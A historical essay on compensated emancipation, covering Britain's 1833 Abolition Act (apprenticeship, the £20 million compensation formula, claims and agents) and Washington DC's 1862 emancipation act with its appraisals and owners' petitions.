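Employers could no longer whip or imprison workers on their own authority. That power passed to special magistrates, up to a hundred of whom could draw salaries from the Crown. The Act prohibited whipping women but allowed magistrates to have men whipped. Colonial laws could also punish apprentices with up to fifteen extra hours of work a week and require runaways to serve the missing time after the apprenticeship ended.

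Children under six became free immediately, as did all children born later. But under section 13, if a child under twelve lacked adequate support, a magistrate had to bind the child as an apprentice until twenty-one, normally to the mother's employer. Employers had to supply food to apprentices but not to free children, so a mother had to feed her free children from whatever she could earn or grow after her compulsory hours. If she couldn't, they could be bound on terms similar to those of New York's free-womb law.

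Even after the *Somerset* case, people who had lived in England could be enslaved again if they went back to a colony. Stephen Lushington, a lawyer and abolitionist, told the Commons about John Lawes, who had escaped from Grenada in 1810, served ten years in the navy and married in England. When Lawes returned to visit his elderly parents, his former owner had him seized. Section 3 of the Act addressed this gap by giving permanent freedom to slaves whose owners had consented to their coming to Britain, but it would not have helped Lawes, because he had escaped.

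Section 8 gave apprentices the right to buy their release at the appraised value of their remaining services, even if the employer objected. This put them in a considerably stronger position than François in Louisiana, who could not make his owners complete the bargain. The price fell as the term ran down. In the example above, it would drop from about £10 at the start to about £7 10s. after two years.

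However, the Act left the method of appraisal to colonial laws, which gave local slaveholders a chance to influence the price. Under a valuation based on services, the strongest and most skilled workers had to pay the most. Apprentices had to earn the money in their free hours, so under section 8 part of their wages could go to the people who already received their unpaid labour.

### Why apprenticeship ended early

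Few people were satisfied with apprenticeship for long. Howick had predicted that apprentices would have no reason to work well, since extra effort would earn them nothing, and that employers would rely on punishment. On 11 June, a speaker sympathetic to the planters predicted that the system would last only two or three years, because abolitionists would keep agitating against it and the masters would be glad to be rid of it. Antigua and Bermuda skipped apprenticeship and freed all enslaved people in 1834.

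Elsewhere, apprentices protested and refused work, and magistrates sent many of them to workhouses, where they faced flogging and the treadmill. Joseph Sturge, a Quaker merchant from Birmingham, travelled to the West Indies in 1836 to collect evidence of the abuses. He returned to lead a campaign for immediate freedom, with large public meetings and petitions to Parliament.

The Act's two end dates added to the pressure. Domestic servants and tradesmen were due to go free on 1 August 1838, while field workers on the same estates owed two more years. Colonial authorities feared that the field workers would refuse to continue. Disputes over who counted as a field worker made the division harder to defend, because the classification determined whether a person served four years or six.

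The government in London resisted a general end to apprenticeship but tightened the law against abuses and urged the colonial legislatures to act. The legislatures ended apprenticeship during 1838, and full freedom came on 1 August. Owners received no further money for the two years of field labour they gave up. In the example, those two years were by then worth about £4 per worker.

### Whether abolition needed payment

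Stanley told the Commons in June that a refusal to compensate the planters would "in effect throw out the whole measure". He had an obvious motive for saying this, since he was asking for the money, but the votes give his claim some support. Several of the 77 members who opposed the grant accepted compensation in principle and objected to the amount or the method. Buxton himself voted for compensation "cheerfully". Even if every pledged member had refused to pay, they could not have carried a bill alone, and it would still have had to pass the House of Lords, where owners and their allies were strong.

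Parliament also needed cooperation in the colonies. It could outlaw slavery from London, but local assemblies would write most of the regulations and local officials would apply them. Stanley warned that assemblies treated with defiance would find a thousand ways to obstruct the measure. The government therefore withheld each colony's compensation until that colony had passed satisfactory laws, which gave assemblies that had ignored Canning's resolutions a reason to comply.

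Historians disagree about how much power the planters still had. Michael Taylor's *The Interest* (2020) describes a lobby that had allies throughout the British establishment, delayed emancipation for years and then secured compensation. On his account, the slaveholders seem unlikely to have given way without payment. Eric Williams, in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), emphasised the economic decline of the West Indian colonies and the threat of revolt. He argued that by 1833 emancipation would come either from above, by an act of Parliament, or from below, by the action of the enslaved. If he was right, Parliament compensated the planters for a loss they would soon have suffered anyway.

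The evidence from 1833 fits a position between these two. Some payment was probably necessary to pass a law that year, but the planters do not seem to have been able to insist on everything they got. They had demanded £20 million and twelve years of labour. When a close vote forced Stanley to halve the term for field workers, they complained but accepted the money. They might also have accepted a smaller grant, but their rejection of the £15 million offered in May does not show how small, because that offer was a loan.

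Waiting might have produced a cheaper settlement. Buxton advised the planters to take the £20 million, because they would not have "the slightest chance" of getting it a year later. But delay would have hurt mainly the roughly 800,000 people still enslaved, and another rising might have ended in a massacre, as the one in Jamaica had.

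## Britain's £20 million: how claims were valued and who was paid

Parliament set the £20 million by bargaining with the planters rather than by adding up what owners stood to lose. The Act of 1833 assigned a board in Whitehall, the Slave Compensation Commission, to divide the money among tens of thousands of claimants in nineteen colonies and in Britain. The commission worked through assistant commissioners in the colonies. Because the total was fixed, a higher valuation for one owner left less for the others.

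### Nineteen shares

Section 45 of the Act, in the Irish Statute Book, told the commissioners how to set each colony's share. They took the number of slaves in the latest returns to the registry in London and multiplied it by the average price of a slave in that colony over the eight years to the end of 1830. They left out sales in which a special condition had affected the price. The product was the colony's assessed value, and it determined the share:

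colony's share = £20 million × (its registered slaves × their average price) ÷ (the sum of that product over all nineteen colonies)

Only relative prices mattered, so the shares would have been the same if slaves had sold for twice as much in every colony. The prices used came from a period that ended before the Jamaican rising of 1831 and the Reform Act, so any effect those events had on slave prices did not change anyone's claim.

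*The Compensation Agency Business* (Bennett and Anson, 2025) gives numbers and average prices for four colonies from the commissioners' table of July 1835. The table below shows these figures, with shillings and pence converted to decimals, and the assessed values calculated from them.

| Colony | Registered slaves | Average price | Assessed value | Share of the £20 million | Share per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
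| Barbados | 82,807 | £47.06 | £3,897,000 | £1,721,000 | £20.79 |
| Cape of Good Hope | 38,427 | £73.50 | £2,824,000 | £1,247,000 | £32.46 |
| Mauritius | 68,613 | £69.71 | £4,783,000 | £2,113,000 | £30.79 |
| Virgin Islands | 5,192 | £31.81 | £165,000 | £73,000 | £14.05 |

The share for the Cape, Mauritius and the Virgin Islands was 44.2 per cent of assessed value, as expected if the commissioners applied the formula correctly. At that rate, £20 million corresponds to a total assessed value of about £45.3 million. The table applies the same rate to Barbados. Parliament set aside slightly more for Barbados, £1,734,353, because it paid the island's owners in government stock and adjusted the amount for the stock's market price.

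*The collection of slavery compensation, 1835–43*, an earlier paper by the same researchers (Anson and Bennett, 2022), gives the Virgin Islands' share as £165,143, but that is the assessed value. If it had been the share, the Virgin Islands, Mauritius and the Cape together would have been due nearly £88,000 more than Parliament put into the account for paying them.

Stanley had told the Commons that all the slaves in the colonies were worth £30 million, which made the £20 million grant look like two-thirds of their value. The commissioners valued them at about £45 million, so owners received 44 per cent of the assessed value in money, in addition to the apprentices' unpaid labour.

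The planters of Barbados thought the formula was unfair to them. On 4 August 1834, three days after the Act took effect, Sir Richard Vyvyan presented a petition from the island's Council and Assembly complaining that they would not recover their full loss. Hansard records that the minister, Rice, defended payment by value, saying the standard was "not what a thing cost, but what it would fetch". He thought an equal payment per head would be unjust because a slave was worth £120 in one island and no more than £35 or £40 in another. He added that he had expected gratitude from the colonial assemblies.

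An equal payment would have been about £26 for each of the more than 760,000 people freed, and Barbados would have gained over £400,000. Bennett and Anson attribute the low prices of slaves in Barbados and Jamaica to exhausted soil, which made estates less productive. Buyers paid for the work they expected to get out of a person, so under Rice's standard the state paid most where that work was most profitable.

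Owners in British Guiana, one of the newer and more productive colonies, received far more per enslaved person than those in Barbados. For example, John Beckles Hyndman, an absentee owner whom Draper traced through the Commission's records, received £24,157 for 464 people on one plantation and £17,386 for 327 on another, a total of £41,544 for 791 people, or about £52.50 each. If that was 44 per cent of their assessed value, they were valued at about £119 each on average. The colony's average could have been somewhat different, since estates had different proportions of skilled workers, children and old people.

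Lord Rolle, the largest claimant in the Bahamas, received £4,333 for 337 people. This was less than £13 per person, a quarter of what Hyndman received.

### From a colony's share to one owner's award

Section 47 of the Act required the commissioners to sort each colony's slaves into classes and find the average value of a slave in each. Caribbean Family History's *Allocation of Compensation* lists three main groups: people who farmed their owner's land, people who farmed someone else's, and people who did other work, such as domestic servants. The commissioners subdivided these groups by skill and rank. People too old or ill to work formed a separate class. Children under six also had their own class, so owners could claim for them even though the Act freed them without any apprenticeship.

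The commissioners divided each colony's money among the classes of enslaved people in proportion to each class's total value, then divided each class's share by the number of people in it to set a single rate per person. Owners' awards therefore depended on how many people they held in each class. The appraisal of any one person affected an award only slightly, through the class average.

In a hypothetical example, a class contains only two enslaved men, one appraised at £100 and the other at £40. Their average value is £70. If the colony's compensation rate is 44 per cent, each man's owner receives about £31, which is 31 per cent of the first man's appraised value and 77 per cent of the second's.

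Such differences caused much of the resentment at the Cape, where appraisers travelled from farm to farm putting a price on each person. For *When Cape Slavery Ended*, Ekama, Fourie and colleagues (2020) transcribed 37,412 of these valuations and matched them to the payments. The appraisers valued the seven slaves of Petrus Jacobus van Blerk, a farmer in the Graaff-Reinet district, at £569. He received £178, or 31 per cent. The appraisals for the whole colony added up to about £3 million, somewhat more than the assessed value in the commissioners' table, but they determined only how the colony's fixed share of £1,247,000 was divided. Officials seem never to have explained this properly, and many owners expected to be paid the appraised amounts.

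The method also had results that must have been unintended. Appraisers gave "head people" on the wharves a lower average value than "inferior people" there, so an owner got less for a foreman than for each of the men under him. The classes had been designed for West Indian plantations and did not suit the Cape's wheat farms, vineyards and town households well.

In the Cape district of George, the appraisers were local officials who owned slaves themselves, and they inflated the values to help their neighbours. Joseph Barry, an appraiser in another district, reported them, and the commissioners had all the enslaved people in George valued again. Because awards followed averages for the whole colony, owners elsewhere with slaves in the same classes would have shared the gain.

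Ekama and colleagues also found wide gaps between districts. Owners in the Cape district, which included Cape Town, received 86 per cent of appraised value, about twice the rate for the colony as a whole. The classes may explain part of this gap. Missing records may also contribute, because the payments the researchers traced fall 14 per cent short of the Cape's allotment.

False classification was a risk in every colony. The National Archives' *1833 abolition of slavery act and compensation claims* warns that claims could differ greatly from the reality on the estates because they were made to get money from the government. An owner who passed off an ordinary field hand as a skilled one would have gained at the expense of the colony's other claimants.

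### Claims and creditors

An owner first submitted a claim to the assistant commissioners in the colony, with proof that he had legally owned the people he was claiming for on the day of emancipation. At the Cape, officials published the claimants' names in the government newspaper, district by district. Anyone else with an interest in the same people could then enter a counterclaim. Most counterclaimants there were mortgagees, lenders who had taken slaves as security.

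The assistant commissioners who handled the paperwork often had money at stake. Officials in London told them to choose appraisers without any "interest or connexion" that might bias them. For the Cape's board, however, the officials wanted men with "a practical knowledge of slaves", and all its members received compensation as owners or mortgagees.

Under rules printed in The Gazette, the government's official journal, the commissioners divided each award according to the priority of claims under the colony's own law. The holder of a first mortgage received what he was owed before the holder of a second, and the owner received whatever was left. Under section 47, legatees and annuitants could also receive a share.

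The rule was hard on indebted owners because the awards covered less than half of assessed value. On a hypothetical estate, the slaves are assessed at £10,000. A merchant holds a £4,000 mortgage on them, and the owner's aunt is next in line with an annuity worth £1,000. Before abolition, selling the slaves would have paid both in full and left the owner £5,000. The award is only about £4,400, so the merchant gets £4,000, the aunt gets £400, and the owner gets no money, though he keeps the land and most of his debts are paid off.

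Sir William Young's grandson lost out in this way on claims in Antigua, Tobago, Grenada and St Vincent. The historian Richard Sheridan was later puzzled not to find Young's heir in the published list of awards. Draper found the explanation in the Commission's correspondence.

If a lawsuit over the slaves was already under way, the commissioners could pay the award into court. For most colonies, the rules then required an official to invest the money in government stock and let the interest accumulate until the judges decided who owned it. Claims that were disputed but not in court stayed with the commissioners, who usually settled them quickly. But disputed claims from the Cape were dealt with last in London, so an owner who needed cash had a strong reason to accept a creditor's demand without contesting it.

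Disputes were most common at the Cape, where about 24 per cent of awards were contested, compared with 7 per cent in Barbados and 5 per cent in Mauritius. Bennett and Anson attribute this to the many small owners there and the variety of work their slaves did, which left more people with a legal interest in the same slaves. Borrowing probably also contributed, since mortgages on slaves at the Cape totalled £400,000 in 1834, nearly a third of the compensation the colony was about to receive.

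In 1838 the Commission published a list of its awards at the request of Daniel O'Connell, who had opposed apprenticeship in the Commons. By then it had settled more than 40,000 awards worth £18.7 million, or 93 per cent of the £20 million. For each award, the list gives the recipient's name, the number of slaves and the sum.

Being listed as a claimant does not prove that a person kept the money. Henry Phillpotts, Bishop of Exeter in the 1830s, claimed compensation as a trustee and executor of the Earl of Dudley's will. He had some control over the money, but it belonged to the estate. In 2006 a speaker told the Church of England's synod that Phillpotts had been a slave owner, and a member of Parliament soon repeated the charge, citing £12,700 in compensation for 655 enslaved people.

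### Owners in Britain

Draper's work on the Commission's records showed that slave-ownership in Britain by the 1830s was much more widespread than historians had generally assumed. They had thought it was confined to a few merchants in London, Liverpool and Bristol who had taken over the estates of failing planters. Large holdings, or debts and incomes that depended on them, were spread through parts of the Anglican landed gentry. Smaller holdings were common in fashionable towns. Some families in Britain had inherited a handful of enslaved people in a colonial port, whom they rented out as servants and passed on in their wills.

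The prospect of payment led some of these owners to identify themselves. Draper describes a "feeding frenzy" in which thousands of Britons came forward once the state had put a price on their claims. He thinks ownership had been spreading through British society since 1807, as family claims on the estates multiplied. That is plausible, but there is no earlier census of owners to compare with the 1830s records.

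Draper and his colleagues at University College London later put every award into a public database. Hall, Draper and McClelland (2014) report in *Legacies of British Slave-Ownership* that it covers 47,000 people and includes biographies of some 3,000 of them. They found very few who had given up their slaves or refused the compensation.

About half the money stayed in Britain, where only about 3,000 of the recipients lived, according to London Reconnections' *Slavery and the Railways, Part 1*. On those figures, the average payment was about £3,300 in Britain and about £230 in the colonies. The colonial average includes many people who owned one or two slaves. At the Cape, most owners were small farmers of Dutch descent, and few lived in Britain.

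Hyndman belonged to the wealthy minority. His father once played the violin in public houses, then made a fortune in Demerara, later part of British Guiana, partly by buying estates cheaply from Dutch planters alarmed at the British takeover. Hyndman went to Eton and Cambridge and qualified as a barrister, but never practised. His son, H. M. Hyndman, who founded Britain's first Marxist party, told much of this story in his autobiography but left out the £41,544.

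### Raising and collecting the money

The government borrowed £15 million of the £20 million in August 1835 from a syndicate of London bankers led by Nathan Mayer Rothschild and Moses Montefiore. From October, it used the loan to pay slaveholders in Jamaica, British Guiana and most of the other colonies in cash. It also put about a third of the loan into government stock to cover claims in litigation.

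For the remaining £5 million, the government issued more of an existing stock, the 3.5% Reduced Annuities, and gave it directly to claimants. Each £100 of stock paid its holder £3.50 a year in interest and could be sold at any time on the London Stock Exchange. Most of the stock went to owners in Barbados, the Virgin Islands, the Cape and Mauritius. The legislatures of Barbados and the Virgin Islands had been slow to ratify the Act, and Parliament had delayed emancipation in the Cape and Mauritius, which were more distant.

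All awards earned interest from the date of emancipation, but the claimant or a representative had to collect them in London. Whoever went picked up a certificate at the National Debt Office and took it to the Bank of England. Payment in London suited owners who lived in Britain and was probably a concession to their lobby. For a farmer at the Cape with one or two slaves, the voyage could easily have cost more than the award.

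Merchants and bankers took up the business of collecting compensation for owners. Bennett and Anson examined 18,930 transactions in the Bank's ledgers for the £5 million in stock and found that 27 agents had handled about two-thirds of the money. Owners collected barely 1 per cent of the uncontested awards in person. Elizabeth Christina Rowles of Cape Town was one of the few who did. She travelled to London in 1837 and withdrew fourteen awards within two weeks, some for herself and the rest for other people.

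Agents could collect the money for a commission, lend the owner the value of the award at interest until it arrived, or buy the claim outright for less than it was worth. The big firms preferred to lend or buy. They usually worked in pairs, with a merchant in the colony signing up claimants and a London house supplying the funds. Thomas Blyth, Sons & Co. was especially well placed in Mauritius. James Blyth sat on the local commission that judged claims, while his brother Henry collected 1,302 awards in London and earned about £25,000 in fees.

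Profits generally ran from 2 to 10 per cent of an award, but some owners lost much more. In November 1835, the Lieutenant-Governor of Guiana warned that buyers were exploiting the ignorance and alarm of the smaller proprietors to get their claims at "a most enormous discount". According to Ekama and colleagues, owners at the Cape who sold to agents probably lost 5 to 25 per cent of their slaves' estimated value in costs.

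The claim that Afrikaner owners lost four-fifths of the value of their slaves seems about right for those who made the worst bargains with agents, but too high for most of the others. Histories of South Africa often repeat the claim and count the loss among the causes of the Great Trek, the migration of Afrikaner farmers out of the colony. An owner paid at the Cape's average rate received 44 per cent of his slaves' value. He kept 19 per cent, a loss of about four-fifths, if an agent's costs took 25 per cent of the slaves' value, and 39 per cent if they took 5 per cent.

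The agents also strengthened the position of creditors. Many agents were partners in firms that had lent to planters for years, and when an owner's award passed through his lender's books, the lender could usually deduct the debt before the owner spent the money.

### Where the money went

Few people kept the stock. Agents commonly sold it within days to jobbers, dealers who traded securities on their own account. One jobber, John Francis Maubert, bought 44.5 per cent of the compensation stock paid out in May 1836. When the government converted the 3.5% Reduced Annuities to a lower rate in 1844, only 36 of the 799 account holders who had collected compensation still held any, worth a total of £66,151.

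The agents needed cash to cover what they had advanced. Planters needed it to pay debts and hire labour, and anyone with spare money could earn 5 to 8 per cent by lending it in the Caribbean. Railway shares were also booming. The University College London database includes 487 railway investments by 175 slave owners, though they may have used money other than their compensation.

Hall and colleagues trace more of the money into insurance, banking and the new colonies in Australia. Nathaniel Snell Chauncy, a merchant and former slave owner, instructed his executors in his 1848 will to sell his Caribbean property and invest the proceeds in railways or other companies in Britain, Ireland or the colonies. Other owners stayed in sugar, and some absentees with estates in British Guiana and Trinidad brought in indentured workers, who were bound to an employer for a term of years. Booker Brothers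 used the upheaval after abolition to grow from agents and managers into large landowners.

At the Cape, the merchants of Cape Town who handled the payments seem to have gained most. Ekama and colleagues found that compensation was distributed more unequally than the slaves' appraised value, and that the difference affected the poorest farmers most.

Economists have recently studied how the payments affected the colonies. The Economic History Society's *Wages of sin* examines why plantations outlived slavery when emancipation should have forced planters to bargain with free workers or fail. Brundage, a doctoral candidate in economics at Colorado State University, argues that compensation helped owners continue plantation production, mistreat former slaves and keep power. Comparing Caribbean territories, Brundage finds that higher compensation led to lower income per head in 2019, and that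 weaker institutions account for about a third of the effect.

The formula makes this hard to prove. Every colony received the same percentage of its assessed value, so there was no colony where slaves were expensive and compensation per person was low. Anything that made slaves expensive, such as fertile land or a shortage of workers, could also have shaped a territory's later history. Brundage tries to solve this problem by using population density, reasoning that thinly populated territories had fewer workers and higher slave prices. This approach works only if density did not affect modern incomes in some other way. It might well have, since freed people in a thinly populated colony had a better chance of getting their own land.

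The compensation records also help show who had grown rich from slavery before 1833. *Slavery and the British Industrial Revolution* combines them with other data and estimates that slavery wealth raised Britain's total income by about as much as a decade of economic growth. This estimate covers the profits of slavery before abolition and does not measure the effect of the £20 million.

### The debt until 2015

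British taxpayers paid interest on the borrowing long after slaveholders had collected their awards. Full Fact's *This is what we know about the government loan* (2020) explains that in 1927 the government merged the remaining debt into a new gilt, or government bond, which it did not have to repay before 1957. It redeemed that bond in 2015 as part of a wider debt restructuring.

In this sense, Britain "paid off" the loan in 2015. But between the 1830s and 1927 the government would have offered investors a choice between repayment and a new bond. The Treasury has no record of how many chose repayment or how much of the original debt remained in 1927, so nobody knows how much of the 2015 repayment was for debt from the abolition loan, and it could have been very little.

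The people who received the stock as compensation had sold nearly all of it by 1844, and Bennett and Anson conclude that their direct descendants could not still have held any of it in 2015. The money paid out that year went to ordinary bondholders, not to slaveholders' families.

Anson and Bennett put the £20 million at about £2 billion in August 2022 prices, which adjusts only for inflation and so shows roughly what the money would buy. Incomes have risen much faster than prices since the 1830s, and a comparison based on incomes gives about £17 billion. The economy has grown faster still, and Full Fact notes that measures based on its size can exceed £100 billion. Comparing the grant with the whole economy is the better guide to what the country gave up. The grant was about 5 per cent of a year's national product and 40 per cent of the Treasury's annual tax income.

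## Washington DC's emancipation act of 1862

In Washington's settlement of 1862, as in Britain's, the legislature voted a fixed sum and a commission divided it among the owners. But Congress did not require an apprenticeship, so about 3,000 people became free as soon as the Act passed and owed their former owners no more work. Congress also paid only owners who had not supported the Confederacy in the Civil War.

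### Why Congress could act, and why it waited until 1862

The Constitution left each state to decide on slavery within its borders, but it gave Congress "exclusive legislation in all cases whatsoever" over the District of Columbia. In 1801 Congress used that power to keep the laws of Maryland and Virginia, including their slave codes, in force there.

For the next sixty years, abolitionists lacked the votes to change this. The American Anti-Slavery Society began a petition campaign in 1835. *Emancipation in the District of Columbia*, an essay from the digital history project Civil War Washington, reports that more than 400,000 petitions and resolutions reached Congress in the first year. Southern members responded with a "gag rule" under which the House set the petitions aside without discussion. In January 1849 Abraham Lincoln, then a congressman from Illinois, drafted a plan for gradual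 emancipation in the District with payment to owners, but he withdrew it for lack of support. The next year Congress banned the slave trade in the District but not slavery itself.

Secession removed most of the southern members from Congress. Clement Vallandigham, an Ohio Democrat who opposed the emancipation bill, complained that not ten men in the previous Congress would have voted for it. Slavery in the capital had also shrunk enough to make compensating slaveholders cheap. The enslaved share of Washington's population fell from 12 per cent in 1830 to 3 per cent in 1860.

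Senator Henry Wilson of Massachusetts introduced the bill on 16 December 1861. He included compensation to win over Democrats and conservative Republicans, especially those from the border states, the slave states that had stayed in the Union. The Senate passed the bill by 29 votes to 14 on 3 April 1862, and the House by 92 to 38 on 11 April. President Lincoln signed it on 16 April. Wilson later published the debates in *Antislavery Measures of the 37th and 38th Congresses* (1865).

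### The terms of the Act

The U.S. Congress passed an Act freeing everyone held to "service or labor" in the District "by reason of African descent". Anyone who kidnapped a freed person to re-enslave them faced five to twenty years in prison.

Owners had ninety days to petition for payment. Each had to describe the people he claimed for, explain how he had acquired them, and swear that he had neither fought against the United States nor given "aid or comfort" to the rebellion. The oath did not count as evidence of the facts in the petition, so claimants also brought witnesses. The Act barred any claim based on a transfer from someone who had aided the rebellion, which prevented Confederates from collecting payment by transferring slaves to loyal friends.

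The act also barred claims for anyone brought into the District after it passed. Without that rule, a Maryland slaveholder could have brought enslaved people across the boundary and, in effect, sold them to the Treasury.

Three commissioners, appointed by the president with the Senate's consent, had nine months to judge the claims. Congress set aside up to $1 million for the payments and the commission's expenses. If a lender or rival owner also claimed an interest in an enslaved person, the Treasury held the money for sixty days so that the other claimant could go to court.

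The act set aside a separate $100,000 for Black residents, newly freed or already free, who wished to emigrate to Haiti, Liberia or another country the president chose. The government could spend no more than $100 on each emigrant. Freed people who stayed received nothing and had to pay the court clerk 25 cents for a certificate proving they were free.

### Objections and replies in Congress

Opponents in the Senate first denied that Congress had the power to pass the bill. William Fessenden of Maine replied that Congress could do in the District whatever a legislature could do in its own state, unless the Constitution forbade it, and that this included appropriating money. James Bayard of Delaware agreed that Congress had the power, though he thought the bill would do great harm.

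In the House, William Wadsworth of Kentucky argued that it was unconstitutional to pay only loyal owners. He may have been thinking of the Fifth Amendment, which requires just compensation regardless of an owner's politics. John Hickman of Pennsylvania answered that a man who repudiated the Constitution could not claim its protection.

Several members of Congress wanted the District's voters to approve the bill first. Samuel Pomeroy of Kansas said he would consider a referendum fair if Black residents could vote in it, since the question concerned them as much as anyone. The Senate rejected the referendum proposal 24 to 13. In the House, Thaddeus Stevens of Pennsylvania mocked it by suggesting a similar amendment to the rule that the wicked shall be damned, adding "providing that they consent thereto."

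John Crittenden of Kentucky thought that slavery in the capital would "go out like a candle" if Congress let it alone. Another Kentuckian, John Menzies, proposed a free-womb law that would have let children born after 1 May 1862 claim their freedom at eighteen. The House rejected it, and the Senate voted down a different gradual scheme by 27 to 10. Opponents warned that the bill was a first step toward abolition everywhere, and many supporters hoped it was.

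Garrett Davis of Kentucky predicted that freeing slaves where they lived would lead to a war of extermination between the races and moved to send everyone freed by the bill out of the country. James Doolittle of Wisconsin amended the motion to require their consent. The Senate defeated the amended version on a tied vote, then accepted a voluntary emigration fund by 27 to 10.

Charles Wickliffe of Kentucky objected to a clause letting Black witnesses testify before the commissioners, arguing that a man's servant might swear that his master was disloyal, but both houses kept the clause.

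Both sides attacked the payments. Pomeroy wanted to strike them out, and also proposed that the commissioners calculate what master and slave owed each other and pay whoever was owed. Charles Sumner of Massachusetts considered the payments unjust but defended them as a ransom and the only practical way to get a majority. Orville Browning of Illinois proposed raising the average payment to $500 and giving half to the freed person, but only if that person settled abroad. The Senate rejected this, and the Act gave all the compensation to the owners.

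Aaron Harding of Kentucky complained that the government was forcing owners to sell at a price it had set, and said he would have more respect for a man who simply took his property. Owen Lovejoy of Illinois replied by reading a note from Georgetown, in the District. In it, Louis Mackall gave James Harod, a free man, "the privilege of buying his wife and child for the sum of $1,100". Mackall had since sent the wife, the child and a baby born later to a slave pen in Baltimore.

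Lazarus Powell of Kentucky told the Senate that owners would not get a quarter of their slaves' value, because the bill paid at most $300 for each. Wilson pointed out that the $300 was an average, and that the government might pay $800 or more for some people and very little for others.

### How the $300 average worked

Powell's mistake is still common. The US National Archives' *The District of Columbia Emancipation Act*, the U.S. Senate's website and the National Park Service's *Emancipation in Washington, D.C* all describe the compensation as up to $300 for each person. The Act limited only the "entire sum" of the awards, which could not exceed $300 multiplied by the number of people lawfully held. The commissioners appraised each person and then reduced all the appraisals by the same proportion to fit the limit:

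payment = appraised value × ($300 × number of people paid for) ÷ total appraised value

The limit on compensation for 2,989 people was $896,700. *I Held George Washington's Horse*, Mitchell's study of the commission's records, reports that owners received 43.8 per cent of appraised value. It gives the total appraisal as roughly $2,074,000, but 43.8 per cent of that is about $908,000, which exceeds the limit. The true total was probably $2,047,000, with two digits later swapped, since 43.8 per cent of that is within about $100 of the limit.

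The sculptor Clark Mills petitioned for compensation for Philip Reid, who worked in Mills's foundry and helped cast the Statue of Freedom for the Capitol dome. Mills described Reid as "smart in mind, a good workman in a foundry" and valued him at $1,500, having paid $1,200 for him years earlier. The Treasury's report, which the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center displays, lists a payment to Mills of $350.40 for Reid. Payments were 43.8 per cent of appraised value, so the commissioners appraised Reid at $800.

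In the table below, the appraisals of Reid and the Hawkins family are calculated from the payments, and the other two payments are calculated from the appraisals.

| Person | Appraised value | Payment to owner |
|---|---|---|
| A blacksmith, the highest appraisal | $1,800 | $788 |
| Mary Ann Hawkins, house servant, 26 | $900 | $394 |
| Philip Reid, foundry worker, 42 | $800 | $350 |
| Abraham Lincoln Hawkins, 1½ | $100 | $43 |
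| A two-month-old baby, the lowest appraisal | $25 | $11 |

Slaveholders in Washington received about 44 per cent of appraised value, almost the same share as British slaveholders. The British commissioners based payments on the average value of each class of enslaved people, while Washington's owners received the same percentage of each individual's appraised value.

### The appraisals at City Hall

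Lincoln chose Daniel Goodloe to chair the commission. Goodloe was an abolitionist from North Carolina who had published a pamphlet in favour of compensated emancipation. After one nominee declined and another died, the other two members were Horatio King and John Brodhead, both New Englanders.

The commissioners had no current prices to work from because Congress had banned slave sales in the District in 1850 and the war had nearly stopped the trade in Baltimore. They therefore used 1860 prices and paid Bernard Campbell, a Baltimore slave dealer, $500 to apply them over the summer. Goodloe, one of the commissioners, told the Treasury that a fair award would have been impossible without someone like Campbell.

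The people Campbell priced were already free, but their former owners still had to bring them to City Hall. He examined each person, asked about age, health and occupation, and sometimes had them open their mouths to show their teeth. The commissioners checked old people's ages by asking what public events they remembered, and one man said he had held George Washington's horse. The commissioners saw fifty to a hundred people a day in front of a crowd.

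Almost every owner claimed that his slaves were in perfect health, while many of the slaves described fits, palsy and ruptures. Mitchell attributes these accounts to a sense of drama, but the slaves also had no reason to help a former owner get a better price. Some slaves had already left with northern regiments. If an owner could not produce someone, the commissioners accepted his oath that he had searched diligently, along with witnesses who could describe the person.

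Using 1860 prices made the owners' loss look larger but did not raise the total paid. In November 1861 a Georgetown merchant had bought a girl of thirteen for $225. The commissioners appraised her at $900, and at the standard rate he received $394, 75 per cent more than he had paid. Goodloe had estimated in August 1861 that slaves were still worth about $300 each on average. If he was right, the Act paid owners roughly the wartime value of the people they lost, but less than half of the pre-war value. One Washington owner called the Act the only hope of "ever getting anything whatever for our negroes".

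### What the petitions record

Charles Homiller, a butcher in Georgetown, claimed $8,350 for twelve people. In his petition, he wrote that he had bought Mary Ann Hawkins about twenty-two years earlier, when she was three or four years old. Hawkins had a ten-year-old daughter, Virginia, and had named her youngest son Abraham Lincoln. Homiller called Hawkins a "good, thorough, house servant" with a pleasant face, and said that Virginia promised to be the same.

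Homiller received $3,263, or 39 per cent of what he had asked, according to Civil War Washington's *Mining the Compensated Emancipation Petitions*. At the standard rate, that payment implies a total appraisal of $7,450, so the commissioners thought he had overvalued the twelve people by only about an eighth. The rest of the shortfall came from the limit in the Act.

Few other sources describe as many enslaved people in one place as these petitions do, but owners wrote them to get money. The printed form called for any skills that raised a person's value and any defects that lowered it. Owners reported many scars, burns and missing fingers, but none attributed an injury to punishment. Buyers took whipping scars as a sign of defiance and paid less, so the petitions are poor evidence of how often owners beat people. One owner did admit that Louisa Gantt, a mother of three, was in poor health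 from nursing her baby and "probably by overwork".

The petitions also show that many owners lived on the wages of people they enslaved. Ann Bisco, a widow in Georgetown, hired out sixteen of her thirty-two slaves for about $900 a year. Margaret Barber, also a widow, made $1,440 a year by hiring people out. She put her compensation of $9,500 into government bonds, which at 6 per cent would have brought her $570 a year, although she no longer had to support thirty-odd people.

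Freed people often left such households. In 1866 the Freedmen's Bureau, a federal agency, found only 77 of those freed by the Act still working for their former owners. Lucian Jones, who had been owned by a member of Holy Trinity church, found work driving a cart. He rented a pew in the same church from 1867, according to Holy Trinity's *Article 12 Emancipation* (2025), and later pumped the organ bellows instead of paying cash.

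### Who was paid and who was refused

Owners filed 966 petitions covering about 3,100 people. According to *The Smith Minor Petition* (Sayle, 1965), the commissioners approved 909 petitions in full and 21 in part, and rejected 36. The National Archives gives the number of people paid for as 2,989, while Sayle gives 2,981. Sayle also counts 111 people for whom owners received nothing, and adding them to the National Archives figure gives exactly 3,100. The largest award was $17,771.85, to George Washington Young for sixty-nine people. After paying its expenses, the commission returned nearly $80,000 of the original $1 million.

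Civil War Washington describes the 111 people as too young, old or infirm to have any value. That cannot be true of all of them, since they must include everyone named in the 36 rejected petitions. The commissioners rejected claims if the title was doubtful, the person had run away more than two years before the Act, or the owner was disloyal. They referred another thirteen petitions, filed after the deadline, to Congress.

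The commissioners required an overt act, not just sympathy with the South, to find a claimant disloyal. Lucinda Matthews of Georgetown had two sons in the Confederate army, and a neighbour reported that she favoured their cause. She swore that she was loyal and had opposed her sons' decision, and the commissioners paid her.

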